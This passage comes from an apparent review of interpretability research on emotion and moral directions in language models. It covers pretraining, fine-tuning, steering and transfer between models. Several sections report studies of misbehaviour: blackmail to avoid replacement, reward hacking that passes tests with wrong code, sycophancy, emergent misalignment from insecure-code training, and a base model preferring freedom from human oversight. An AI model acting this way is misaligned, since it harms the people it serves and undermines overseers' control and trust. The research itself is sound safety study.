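Jeong considers three reasons why the small models might arrange emotions similarly. Learning to predict text may lead any capable model to this arrangement. The models may have learned it from the same documents, since their training data probably overlaps heavily. Or the arrangement may come from the way English speakers write about feelings. Jeong's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all the models learned from human writing, largely in English.

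Training two models on separate collections of English would test whether their agreement comes from shared documents. If they still agreed, the cause could be English or the training task. Comparing models trained on different languages would only partly separate those two causes, because people who speak different languages have many of the same experiences, and their writing may reflect this even if their languages divide up the emotions differently. Both experiments would also need new test passages for each model, because using the same passages could itself produce agreement.

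Murphy and Brostow tested one simple version of the language explanation, that words that often appear together, such as "doctor" and "nurse", end up with similar vectors in every model. When they removed what such co-occurrence predicts, agreement between model families fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something else, possibly a more complex pattern in the training text.

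Much of the agreement does not depend on what the layers learned. The output vectors alone have a score of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow replaced all the layers of ten models with random ones but kept the trained output vectors, the score was 0.57. Training the layers therefore adds about 0.2 to the agreement already present between the models' fixed vectors for words.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that shared text is not the only cause of similarity between models. Murphy and Brostow used 19 models that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes and had never processed text. They fitted a rotation between the classifiers and the language models on more than 580 class names and tested it on 120 others. Vectors from the language models steered the classifiers towards the right objects, and the reverse also worked. The transferred vectors had only 20 to 23 per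 cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two thirds of that effect applied equally to closely related classes.

The classifiers cannot have learned this from documents that the language models also read. Some of the agreement probably arises because related objects look alike in photographs and are described in similar ways in text. But people chose the classes and labelled the photographs, so human categories still influenced the training. The result is also hard to extend to emotions and morality, because photographs cannot show what remorse and guilt have in common, as they can for elephants and other animals.

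## Comparing models before, during and after fine-tuning

Models from different developers may arrange concepts similarly because they learned from similar text. If so, the arrangement should already exist after pretraining, before each developer trains its model as an assistant. Researchers can check this by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Some developers also release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

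### Moral directions form early in pretraining

The Allen Institute for AI has published 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of pretraining OLMo-2 1B. For each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes for the six moral foundations and averaged the cosine similarities between the probes' directions over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
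| 0 | 0.06 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96 to 98 |

Before training, the probes perform at chance and their directions are almost unrelated. The mean cosine between them peaks by step 5,000, then gradually falls towards its value in the finished model, about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the relationships between the foundations settle before the probes reach full accuracy. The lead is short, though. At step 2,000 the cosine is already near its later values and accuracy is about ten points below its maximum, but by step 5,000 accuracy has almost reached that maximum.

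Part of the rise in the cosine may come from the probes becoming less noisy. Suppose that each probe's direction has a cosine of r with the true direction, and that the errors of different probes are independent. Then

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx r^2 \times \text{true cosine}$$

If r were 0.73, a true cosine of 0.34 would be measured as 0.18, the value found at step 1,000. The moral foundations could therefore have been related very early in training, while the probes were too noisy to show it. Retraining the probes on resampled sentences at each checkpoint would give an estimate of r.

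The mean cosine also cannot show whether each direction stays in place, because all six could turn together without changing the angles between them. It is sensitive to random choices in training the probes, too. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed, the value varied between about 0.28 and 0.38, a range twice as large as the later decline from 0.34 to 0.29. Fixing the seed removed this variation, but the decline would be more convincing if it appeared with several seeds.

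### Correct answers about false beliefs come late

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Pamela Rivière and colleagues tracked how models performed on false-belief tasks over the course of pretraining. They studied the models' behaviour rather than training probes, comparing the probabilities that Olmo2 and Pythia models gave to two possible next words in 192 unfinished stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the right word is "garage". In the true-belief version, David sees Marta move the wine, so the right word is "fridge".

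The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve either, despite its larger training set. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Models therefore seem to need both size and a lot of training text to do well on these stories.

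Even the two larger models did not reliably track beliefs. At the end of that stage, they did better than chance on false-belief stories when the last sentence contained "thinks" and worse than chance when it did not. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped suddenly late in pretraining, while accuracy on false-belief stories rose. Both changes could occur if the model learned to favour the earlier location after "thinks", since people often use this verb when the person they are describing is wrong.

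A further test supports this explanation. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet when the last sentence was about what Marta "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model wrongly favoured the garage. In Rivière and colleagues' statistical analysis, the verb multiplied the odds of the wrong location by about nine. David having a false belief multiplied them by about two and a half, although his belief has no bearing on what Marta knows. The model therefore responds to whether somebody in the story is mistaken, but does not reliably connect the mistake with the right person.

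The same model learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, and it reported the locations more accurately. It could also name the person who moved the object, but it tended to name the same person when asked who had first put the object in place. Post-training helped most with false-belief stories that did not contain "thinks", but it did not remove the verb's influence.

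The moral and false-belief results can't be placed on a single timeline because the tasks differed. Reblitz-Richardson's probes only had to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, while the models in the false-belief tests had to connect several events and produce an answer. A probe might detect David's belief thousands of training steps before a model answers correctly. But Bortoletto and colleagues' belief probes also did poorly in Pythia, so those models' errors probably don't come only from difficulty turning a represented belief into an answer.

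### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two versions initially have the same axes. Researchers can therefore compare their vectors directly, which they cannot do with separately trained models. A simple approximation helps to distinguish the changes that fine-tuning could make:

$$\text{a concept's effect on the output} \approx g\,\big(v \cdot h(x)\big)$$

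Here h(x) is the model's activation on text x, v is the concept direction, and g is how strongly the output responds to movement along v. Fine-tuning could rotate v, so that fear, for example, lies along a new direction. It could change h(x), so that the same text activates fear more or less strongly. Or it could change g, so that the same activation of fear has a different effect on the reply.

Each change needs its own measurement. The cosine between the directions for fear in the base and tuned versions would show whether the direction has turned. Projecting both versions' activations onto one fixed direction shows how strongly each version activates it, provided its meaning hasn't changed. Measuring g requires an intervention, such as steering both versions with the same vector. Laubrock's results on authorship and negation mostly point to a change in g, because probes trained on the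 base models still worked after post-training even though the models' answers changed.

### Moral directions in base and tuned models

Yu and colleagues also ran their Reddit test on the instruction-tuned versions of their seven base models. For each foundation, they compared how far the base and tuned versions separated the posts, in standard deviations, at the layer where the base model did so best.

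The effects of tuning differed between models. Separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A rise of that size, from 0.35 to 0.70 for example, would increase the share of correctly ranked pairs of posts from about 60 to 69 per cent. Separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The larger Qwen models mostly showed smaller decreases, and in Llama-3.1-70B separation changed by no more than 0.14 for any foundation.

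The choice of layer makes the decreases less convincing than the increases. Yu and colleagues picked the layer where the base model's score was highest, so the tuned version's score there would tend to be lower even if tuning had no systematic effect. Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest average separation of the base models, so its score could fall the furthest. Choosing the layer using half of the posts and measuring the change on the other half would remove the effect of chance in the sample of posts.

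Separation also combines several of the possible changes, because it depends on the direction for each foundation, how strongly the posts activate it, and how widely the scores vary within each group. Yu and colleagues describe tuning as selectively rewiring moral geometry that formed in pretraining. The base models already separate the posts, which supports the claim that the geometry formed in pretraining, but a change in separation does not show that a moral direction has turned.

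Yu and colleagues also measured how often a direction seems to point the wrong way. They call a layer reversed if the median labelled post scores lower than the median baseline post. The reversal rate is the share of reversed layers, averaged over the five foundations. Tuning reduced it from 33 to 4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The rate fell or stayed nearly constant in five of the seven models, and no model got significantly worse.

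The direction comes from one-sentence scenarios, so it may also contain differences in style or topic that affect Reddit posts in the opposite way. A reversal therefore does not mean that the model represents care as harm. The measure also counts a tiny reversal as much as a large one. This explains how Llama-3.1-70B could have far fewer reversals after tuning although its separation at the best layer hardly changed. Tuning made its moral directions transfer to Reddit posts more consistently across layers.

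The SAE features closest to the moral directions also differ between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The match is strongest for fairness and loyalty in the base model, and for care and sanctity in the tuned one. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to tuning, but they used a different autoencoder for each version. The two autoencoders had different training text and different rules for choosing active features, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

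### The arrangement of emotions in Gemma 2

Hollowell's comparison of base and tuned Gemma 2 models is the best evidence on how tuning affects the geometry of emotion representations. Hollowell preregistered the measures and, for nearly all of them, set a threshold above which a difference counted as a change. The table shows the tuned value minus the base value for five of these measures, two thirds of the way through each model's layers.

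| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with human valence | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 | 0.15 |
| Second component's correlation with human arousal | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Variation on first component (percentage points) | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 |
| Variation on second component (percentage points) | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |
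| Cosine between nine pairs of similar emotions | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.002 | 0.03 |

Every measure at this depth stayed within its margin. One measure comparing the later layers with each other exceeded its margin, but only because the final layer of the 27B base model differs from the layers before it. The effect disappeared when Hollowell left that layer out.

Correlations that stay within the margin of 0.15 may still have changed. Hollowell based the margin on a formula for correlations from two separate samples, but both models' correlations use the same 45 emotions. Allowing for this would make the margin 6 to 15 times smaller. An additional analysis that did so found small but consistent changes. At every model size, tuning brought the first component slightly closer to human ratings of valence and moved the second further from ratings of arousal, contrary to Hollowell's prediction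 for arousal.

The tables of similarities between emotions also suggest that tuning changes little. Base and tuned versions agree at above 0.99, slightly less than the roughly 0.998 that a model reaches with itself when Hollowell resamples the stories. Surprisingly, a base model and its tuned version were no more alike than two models of different sizes, so tuning changes the arrangement of the emotions about as little as a change of size does.

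Hollowell aligned the two main axes of the base and tuned models, then ranked all 171 emotions by how far they had moved. At every model size, "regretful" was in the top five, "guilty" in the top six and "remorseful" in the top thirteen. The rankings for the 2B and 27B models had a correlation of 0.81, so the differences between emotions are unlikely to be due to chance. Training an assistant to admit mistakes might affect these emotions in particular. But Hollowell detected no effect for a wider group of self-conscious moral emotions, in a test that covered only seven of them.

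Similarity tables cannot show a rotation that all the emotion vectors share. In the other comparison, Hollowell held the directions fixed, using the 171 emotion vectors from each tuned model to read both versions on the same 500 neutral dialogues. The average readings correlated at above 0.99 at every model size. But most of this agreement came from each model's average activation, which affects the readings on every dialogue. When Hollowell subtracted that average, the correlation was 0.83 for the 2B models and 0.95 for the 27B models, but −0.12 for the 9B models. A few strongly varying dimensions caused the disagreement at 9B.

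Tuning can therefore leave the arrangement of emotions almost intact and still change how strongly a text activates them. The changes in activation also depend on the model. The changes in the 2B and 9B models correlated at 0.54 with each other, but at only about 0.2 with those in the 27B model. In the 27B model, tuning lowered activation most for emotions such as nostalgia and guilt, and raised it for "resigned", "docile" and "nervous".

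The depth at which changes occur also depends on the measure. The similarity tables of the base and tuned models differ more in the last third of the network than in the first, but in the 27B model this is due entirely to the last two layers. Average changes in activation do not rise steadily with depth. The emotions most affected in early layers mostly differ from those most affected in late layers, so tuning seems to make at least two separate changes.

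### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied one set of emotion vectors to both the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the last position before the reply. They assumed that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions and did not measure whether post-training had changed the directions. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally charged or challenging for an assistant, such as excessive praise or a question about being replaced by a newer model.

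The model's emotion readings before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Overall, post-training moved the readings towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. It raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and lowered them for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The largest change was for "brooding", whose average cosine with the activations rose from −0.014 to 0.027.

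The changes on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, so post-training had much the same effect on both. A constant shift in the model's average activation could produce this pattern. Hollowell's 9B result shows how much such an average can matter. Subtracting the average from Claude's readings would show whether post-training also changed how the model distinguishes between prompts.

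The replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained version wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The readings changed more in later layers, which fits Sofroniew and colleagues' interpretation that these layers reflect the tone of the planned reply. If so, "gloomy" may be more active only because post-training taught Claude to write more sober replies. The comparison cannot show whether the change in activation causes the change in tone.

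Sofroniew and colleagues also examined how the model's choices depend on emotion vectors. They had the base and post-trained models choose between pairs of activities, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. In both models, activities that activated "blissful" tended to receive high ratings, and activities that activated "hostile" tended to receive low ones. Steering with emotions associated with high ratings also tended to raise ratings. The correlation between an emotion's association with ratings and its steering effect was 0.87 in the base model and 0.85 in the post-trained one, so the pattern of dependence hardly changed, though these correlations don't measure its strength. For moral directions, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found that tuning made steering stronger in some model families and weaker in others.

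For some activities, Claude's ratings changed far more than the emotion readings did:

| Activity | Rating, base | Rating, post-trained | "Hostile", base | "Hostile", post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain scientific concepts simply | 1971 | 2395 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| Format data into tables | 1323 | 1374 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| Be free from human oversight | 1619 | 620 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Help defraud elderly people | 1155 | 583 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

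The base and post-trained models' ratings are not on exactly the same scale, because Sofroniew and colleagues scored the base model's weaker preferences only as wins and losses. The order of preferences can still be compared. The base model preferred being free from human oversight to formatting data, while the post-trained model strongly preferred formatting data. The reading for "hostile" on the oversight activity barely changed, and the reading for "blissful" fell only from 0.006 to 0.000. Changes this small are unlikely to explain such a large drop in preference. Post-training probably changed the choice through something these two vectors do not measure, such as the tendency to refuse.

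### Whether the results conflict

These results are compatible if tuning can have more than one effect. Hollowell found that tuning hardly changes how emotions are represented relative to one another in Gemma 2, but does change how strongly the model activates emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training also changes how strongly Claude activates such vectors. Yu and colleagues' measure of moral separation depends on both direction and activation, so a change in either could affect it.

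The studies also used different models. Yu and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral but not Gemma, so the choice of models may explain the different results, and moral concepts may be no more sensitive to tuning than emotions are. According to Hollowell's summary, Benjamin Reichman and colleagues compared emotion representations in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 in 2026. They found that tuning largely preserved the order of emotions along the main axes, but that the distances between neighbouring emotions were more distorted in the tuned models. Yu and colleagues found their largest increase for care in Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning may therefore have changed how well Llama-3.1-8B separates moral posts while leaving most of its emotional geometry in place, but the two studies used different texts and measures.

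The most useful missing result is a direct comparison of directions before and after tuning. Researchers could build the care and fear directions from the same texts in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, then compute the cosine between each concept's base and tuned directions at every layer. They would also need to estimate how much directions differ through noise alone, by computing the cosine between two directions built from separate halves of the texts in one version.

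### Fine-tuning on one narrow habit

Instruction tuning covers a wide range of tasks, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular change. Narrow fine-tuning changes much less at once. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's purpose as well as a way of writing code. But this evidence comes from the model's replies, so it does not show what changed inside the model.

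In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues took instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and built difference-of-means directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. They then fine-tuned the models on many datasets. Some contained examples of these traits, and others contained mistakes in a single subject, such as medicine or mathematics. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far its average activation at the end of the prompt had moved along the original directions.

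How far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly its replies showed that trait. This supports the view that fine-tuning moves a model along directions it already has. The directions may also have turned a little, but probably not far, since the original ones still predicted the new behaviour well. However, movement along one trait's direction also correlated at 0.34 to 0.86 with the other traits, so these directions may partly measure a general decline in the quality or honesty of the replies.

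Chen and colleagues also added the evil direction to the activations during fine-tuning on harmful data and removed it afterwards. The resulting model showed less of the trait than one fine-tuned without the addition. One explanation is that the added vector already shifted the activations along that direction, so fitting the data required less change to the weights. This result makes it more likely that movement along the direction helps produce the trait rather than just accompanying it.

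Similar experiments with emotion vectors could help show whether training a model to sound calmer weakens its representations of distress or only hides them. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues used preference optimization to reduce expressions of distress in Gemma models. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may teach it to conceal the underlying representations instead of weakening them. Researchers could test this by taking readings with the same distress vectors before and after training. If the readings fall along with the expressions of distress, the training has changed how strongly the model activates the representation. If the replies become calm but the readings stay high, the training has mainly changed how the representation affects the replies.

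## Steering emotion and moral directions

Two models can arrange their emotion directions in the same way and still differ in how those directions affect their replies, which steering can reveal. The most detailed steering experiments on emotions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broadest on morality used 14 open-weight models.

### Claude's choices between activities

To get the Elo ratings that showed how post-training changed Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. The activities ranged from helpful and sociable ones to unsafe ones.

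They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the words naming the activity. The activities' Elo ratings correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector. These correlations don't show that the vectors affect Claude's choices, because an activity's appeal could affect both its rating and the activations.

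Sofroniew and colleagues therefore split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector at the words for the activities in one half, left the other half alone, and asked for all the choices again. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated D points above its rival wins with probability

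$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

If a model chose an activity over an alternative half the time before steering, it would therefore choose that activity 77 per cent of the time after steering with "blissful" and 15 per cent after steering with "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 emotions and found the 0.85 correlation mentioned earlier between an emotion's association with the ratings and its steering effect. This is better evidence than the two large effects alone. All 35 vectors had the same strength, so if steering had only garbled the descriptions, its effects would not have followed the readings from the unsteered model.

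The experiment changes how Claude processes the description of an activity, though, and not necessarily how it chooses. Adding the "hostile" direction at the words "format data into tables" may make the model represent a hostile version of the task, which would explain why it then prefers something else. A useful comparison would be to write the word "hostile" into the description, which might have the same effect.

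The steering was also very strong. Adding a vector half as long as the activation raises the cosine between the two from about 0 to about 0.45. By comparison, the largest average change post-training made to any emotion's cosine was about 0.04, for "brooding". The preference experiment therefore shows how emotion vectors can affect Claude's choices, but not how much they affect them at ordinary levels.

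### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

Much weaker steering changed what Claude did in longer tasks. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 here because the final version so often recognises such scenarios as tests that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

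Another experiment measured reward hacking, which here means passing a programming task's tests without solving the problem. Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It could admit failure, or it could use a formula that passes because the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, but gives wrong sums for other lists. The table shows how often Claude used the formula when the vector was 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

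| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with equally strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for "calm" reduced the rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

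A push of 5 per cent raises the cosine with the emotion vector by about 0.05, which is close to the largest average change from post-training. These results are therefore more relevant to Claude's ordinary behaviour than those of the preference experiment, although steering applies the push throughout the task. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and collected 50 unsteered replies to each. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the reply began. But six versions is a small sample, and making the threat more urgent could raise both the vector's activity and the rate of blackmail.

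Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone cannot explain the results. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model's reasoning became confident, with few moral doubts. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result, so a blackmail rate of zero is not always a sign of better behaviour.

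In tests of sycophancy, steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong, while steering it away from them made it harsher, so neither improved its replies. When one user claimed to paint events before they happened, Claude without steering politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. It called the ability a gift when steered towards "loving", and when steered away from "calm" it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

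Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They stress that this does not imply that Claude feels anything. The emotion vectors are active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's sadness usually persists through a cheerful sentence. The steering results would look the same if Claude were writing the part of a desperate assistant without feeling desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the results would still matter in that case, because the assistant's actions are the model's actions.

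### Moral directions and questionnaire answers

Yu and colleagues tested moral directions with the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate statements on a five-point scale. They added the direction for a foundation at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the five possible answers. They used seven strengths, from −20 to +20 per cent of the typical activation length, and fitted a straight line to the change in score:

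$$\Delta S(\rho) = k\,\rho + \text{error}$$

Here ρ is the strength of the push as a fraction of the activation length, and the slope k measures how steerable the model is. A slope of 1 means the strongest push raises the average rating by 0.2 points.

Steering strength should be expressed as a fraction because activations differ greatly in size between models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering moved all nine models in the expected direction, but the raw changes ranged from 16 units in a Llama 3.2 model to 7,591 in a Gemma 3 model. Most of that range reflects how strongly each model's activations share a common direction, not how strongly the model represents emotions.

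Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 responded almost linearly and with the right sign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction might often pass the same test. The ratings are computed directly from the model's probabilities, so they contain no sampling noise, and a small change to the input of a smooth function changes its output almost linearly, whatever the direction. As in the Reddit test, Yu and colleagues also searched the layers for the best result, here the steepest positive slope among the linear responses. Repeating the whole search with random directions would show how many of the 68 successes depend on moral content.

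The size of the slopes is more informative because it varied widely between models and changed with instruction tuning. The slope rose with tuning from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. At the strongest push, the change in rating rose from 0.08 to 0.28 points for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.52 points for Mistral. But in the four Qwen pairs, the slope was two to four times as steep before tuning as after. Directions built from the same scenarios can therefore have very different effects in different models, and even in two versions of one model.

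Some of the apparent effect of tuning may come from the choice of layer. In a related test with one selected layer per model, Yu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 before tuning and at layer 3 after it. They note that slopes measured in these units tend to be larger in deeper layers, where activation vectors have larger norms. The move to a shallower layer may therefore explain part of the fall in Qwen's slope. The rise in Llama-3.1-8B is the easiest to interpret, because they steered both versions at layer 14. Mistral's selected layer moved from 31 to 11, which would normally lower the slope, so depth does not explain the rise in that model.

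Steerability also differed between foundations. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the same strength changed the care score nearly six times as much as the authority score. Yu and colleagues built a second set of vectors, each from the ten SAE features closest to a moral direction. Across four models and five foundations, these vectors had a stronger effect than the first set in 17 of 20 cases, and in the tuned Llama they also worked for authority and loyalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning merges part of the signal for these two foundations with the signal for social norms, and that the SAE features recover the merged part.

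The SAE vector's stronger effect in that model came with a larger drop on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. At the highest steering strength, the model's score fell by about 3.4 percentage points with the SAE vector, compared with at most 0.6 with the ordinary moral direction. Successful steering also does not show that the moral labels of individual features are correct. One feature near the authority direction responds to job titles, and the ten features together could raise the authority score even if some of them do not represent authority.

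### Values and political views

A vector could pass the questionnaire test just by making the model rate everything higher. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues makes this less likely. They steered the models with the difference between care and authority scenarios, then gave them the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They subtracted each model's average rating from its answers to cancel out any general tendency to give high ratings.

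Based on research on people, steering a model towards care should raise its concern for the welfare of others and lower its attachment to tradition and conformity. The slopes had the predicted sign in 76 per cent of 84 cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The 84 cases are six outcomes for each of 14 models, and two of the six outcomes are summaries that include the other four, so the cases are not independent tests.

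The results also varied sharply between models. All six outcomes had the predicted sign in the tuned Mistral-7B and in all four Llama models, but only one did in the base version of Qwen3-30B and none did in the base version of Mistral-7B. The steering effect therefore extends beyond the moral questionnaire in many models, but not all.

Yu and colleagues expected steering towards care to make models describe themselves as more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of the 14 models. Each model placed itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. They suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that instruction tuning suppresses statements of political identity. Instruction tuning could explain why several tuned models' answers hardly moved, but not why the Llama base models' answers became more conservative. These results do not support the claim in the paper's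 main text that steering recovers the established link between moral foundations and conservatism.

### Fluent joy and incoherent anger

A model's choices among numbered answers cannot show whether it still writes normally, so Choi and Weber asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write single sentences while they steered it towards joy or anger. They steered it by adding the weights of probes that separate joyful from angry Reddit comments at three of the model's 80 layers. Three people who did not know how the sentences were produced then rated all 80 sentences from 1 to 10.

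| Target | Emotional tone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

On the scale for tone, 1 is strongly negative, 5 is neutral and 10 is strongly positive. The raters agreed closely, and the difference in tone was clear. But the sentences steered towards anger were mostly gibberish. Only about half of their words were recognisable English, and about 40 per cent of those were swear words.

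For half of the sentences, Choi and Weber steered the model straight along the line between joy and anger. The shifts in the two directions were equally long and exactly opposite, so the asymmetry must come from the model. They suggest that steering towards anger moves the activations into a region that ordinary text never produces, perhaps because training as an assistant has weakened the model's representations of negative emotion. For the other half, they steered through the neutral emotions. This slightly increased the share of recognisable words after steering towards anger, but did not make the sentences more coherent.

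There were also no unsteered sentences for comparison. An assistant asked for one sentence may well write something mildly pleasant without steering. If so, steering towards joy had to change the text much less than steering towards anger, which could explain much of the difference in coherence. Testing several steering strengths would help, since Claude wrote furious but readable messages when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards "angry".

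### Why the best probe may steer poorly

Choi and Weber steered with the weights of probes, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used differences of means. The choice can matter a great deal, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found. They compared the two methods for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a formula that moves gradually from one to the other:

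$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ measures how much the activations vary among texts with the same label. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely among those texts, as a good probe does. As λ grows, Σ matters less and the result approaches the plain difference of means.

The earlier two-number example helps explain why the two ends suit different purposes. In that example, the difference of means was (1, 1), while a good probe's direction was close to (1, 0). Suppose later layers respond to the sum of the two numbers. Moving one unit along (1, 0) raises the sum by 1. Moving one unit along the difference of means adds about 0.71 to each number, which raises the sum by about 1.4. The probe gives the second number little weight because it is noisy, but that number still affects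 what the model does.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But when they steered the model towards true answers, a direction close to the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference of means. To make the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated neutral sentences.

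For sentiment, when steering and probing used the same texts, the best direction for steering was again closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. In an earlier comparison, the best probe seemed to steer about as well as the difference of means, but it had used longer texts than the ones used for steering. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept in the main setting, though the exact best direction was much less stable.

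Nobody has run this comparison on moral directions or on emotions such as anger, but it suggests another explanation for why Choi and Weber's model produced gibberish. If a probe's direction changes tone inefficiently, the stronger push needed to change it does more damage to everything else. A difference of means might therefore make the same model's output angry but still readable. A difference of means does not always work better, though. When Kwon steered models to respect a sender's intent, it failed and a probe's weights then succeeded, although Kwon had also moved to a later layer.

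### Transfer between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They learned a linear map between each pair of models from 12,800 neutral texts, without any labels for truthfulness or sentiment. Probes and steering vectors need different treatment here. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so the map from model A to model B carries it forwards. A probe turns an activation into a score, so using A's probe in B means first translating B's activations into A's space:

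$$v_B = M_{A \to B}\, v_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\, w_A$$

Here v is a steering vector, w holds a probe's weights, and each M is the matrix of one of the two maps.

Across the 12 combinations of concept, source and target, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12. The models therefore seem to be more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be used to change their behaviour.

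The difference is smaller than those figures suggest. Probe scores were close to their maximum, which makes losses look small. On the d′ scale, which doesn't have this problem, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so the maps may have caused part of the loss.

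Emotion steering fits the same pattern. When Kim and Han transferred an anger direction to Mistral, it had only about half the effect of Mistral's own, even though most of the models agreed closely on anger and joy. Similar directions from different models thus tend to push behaviour the same way, but a transferred direction often has a much weaker effect than the model's own.

### Whether steering only adds related words

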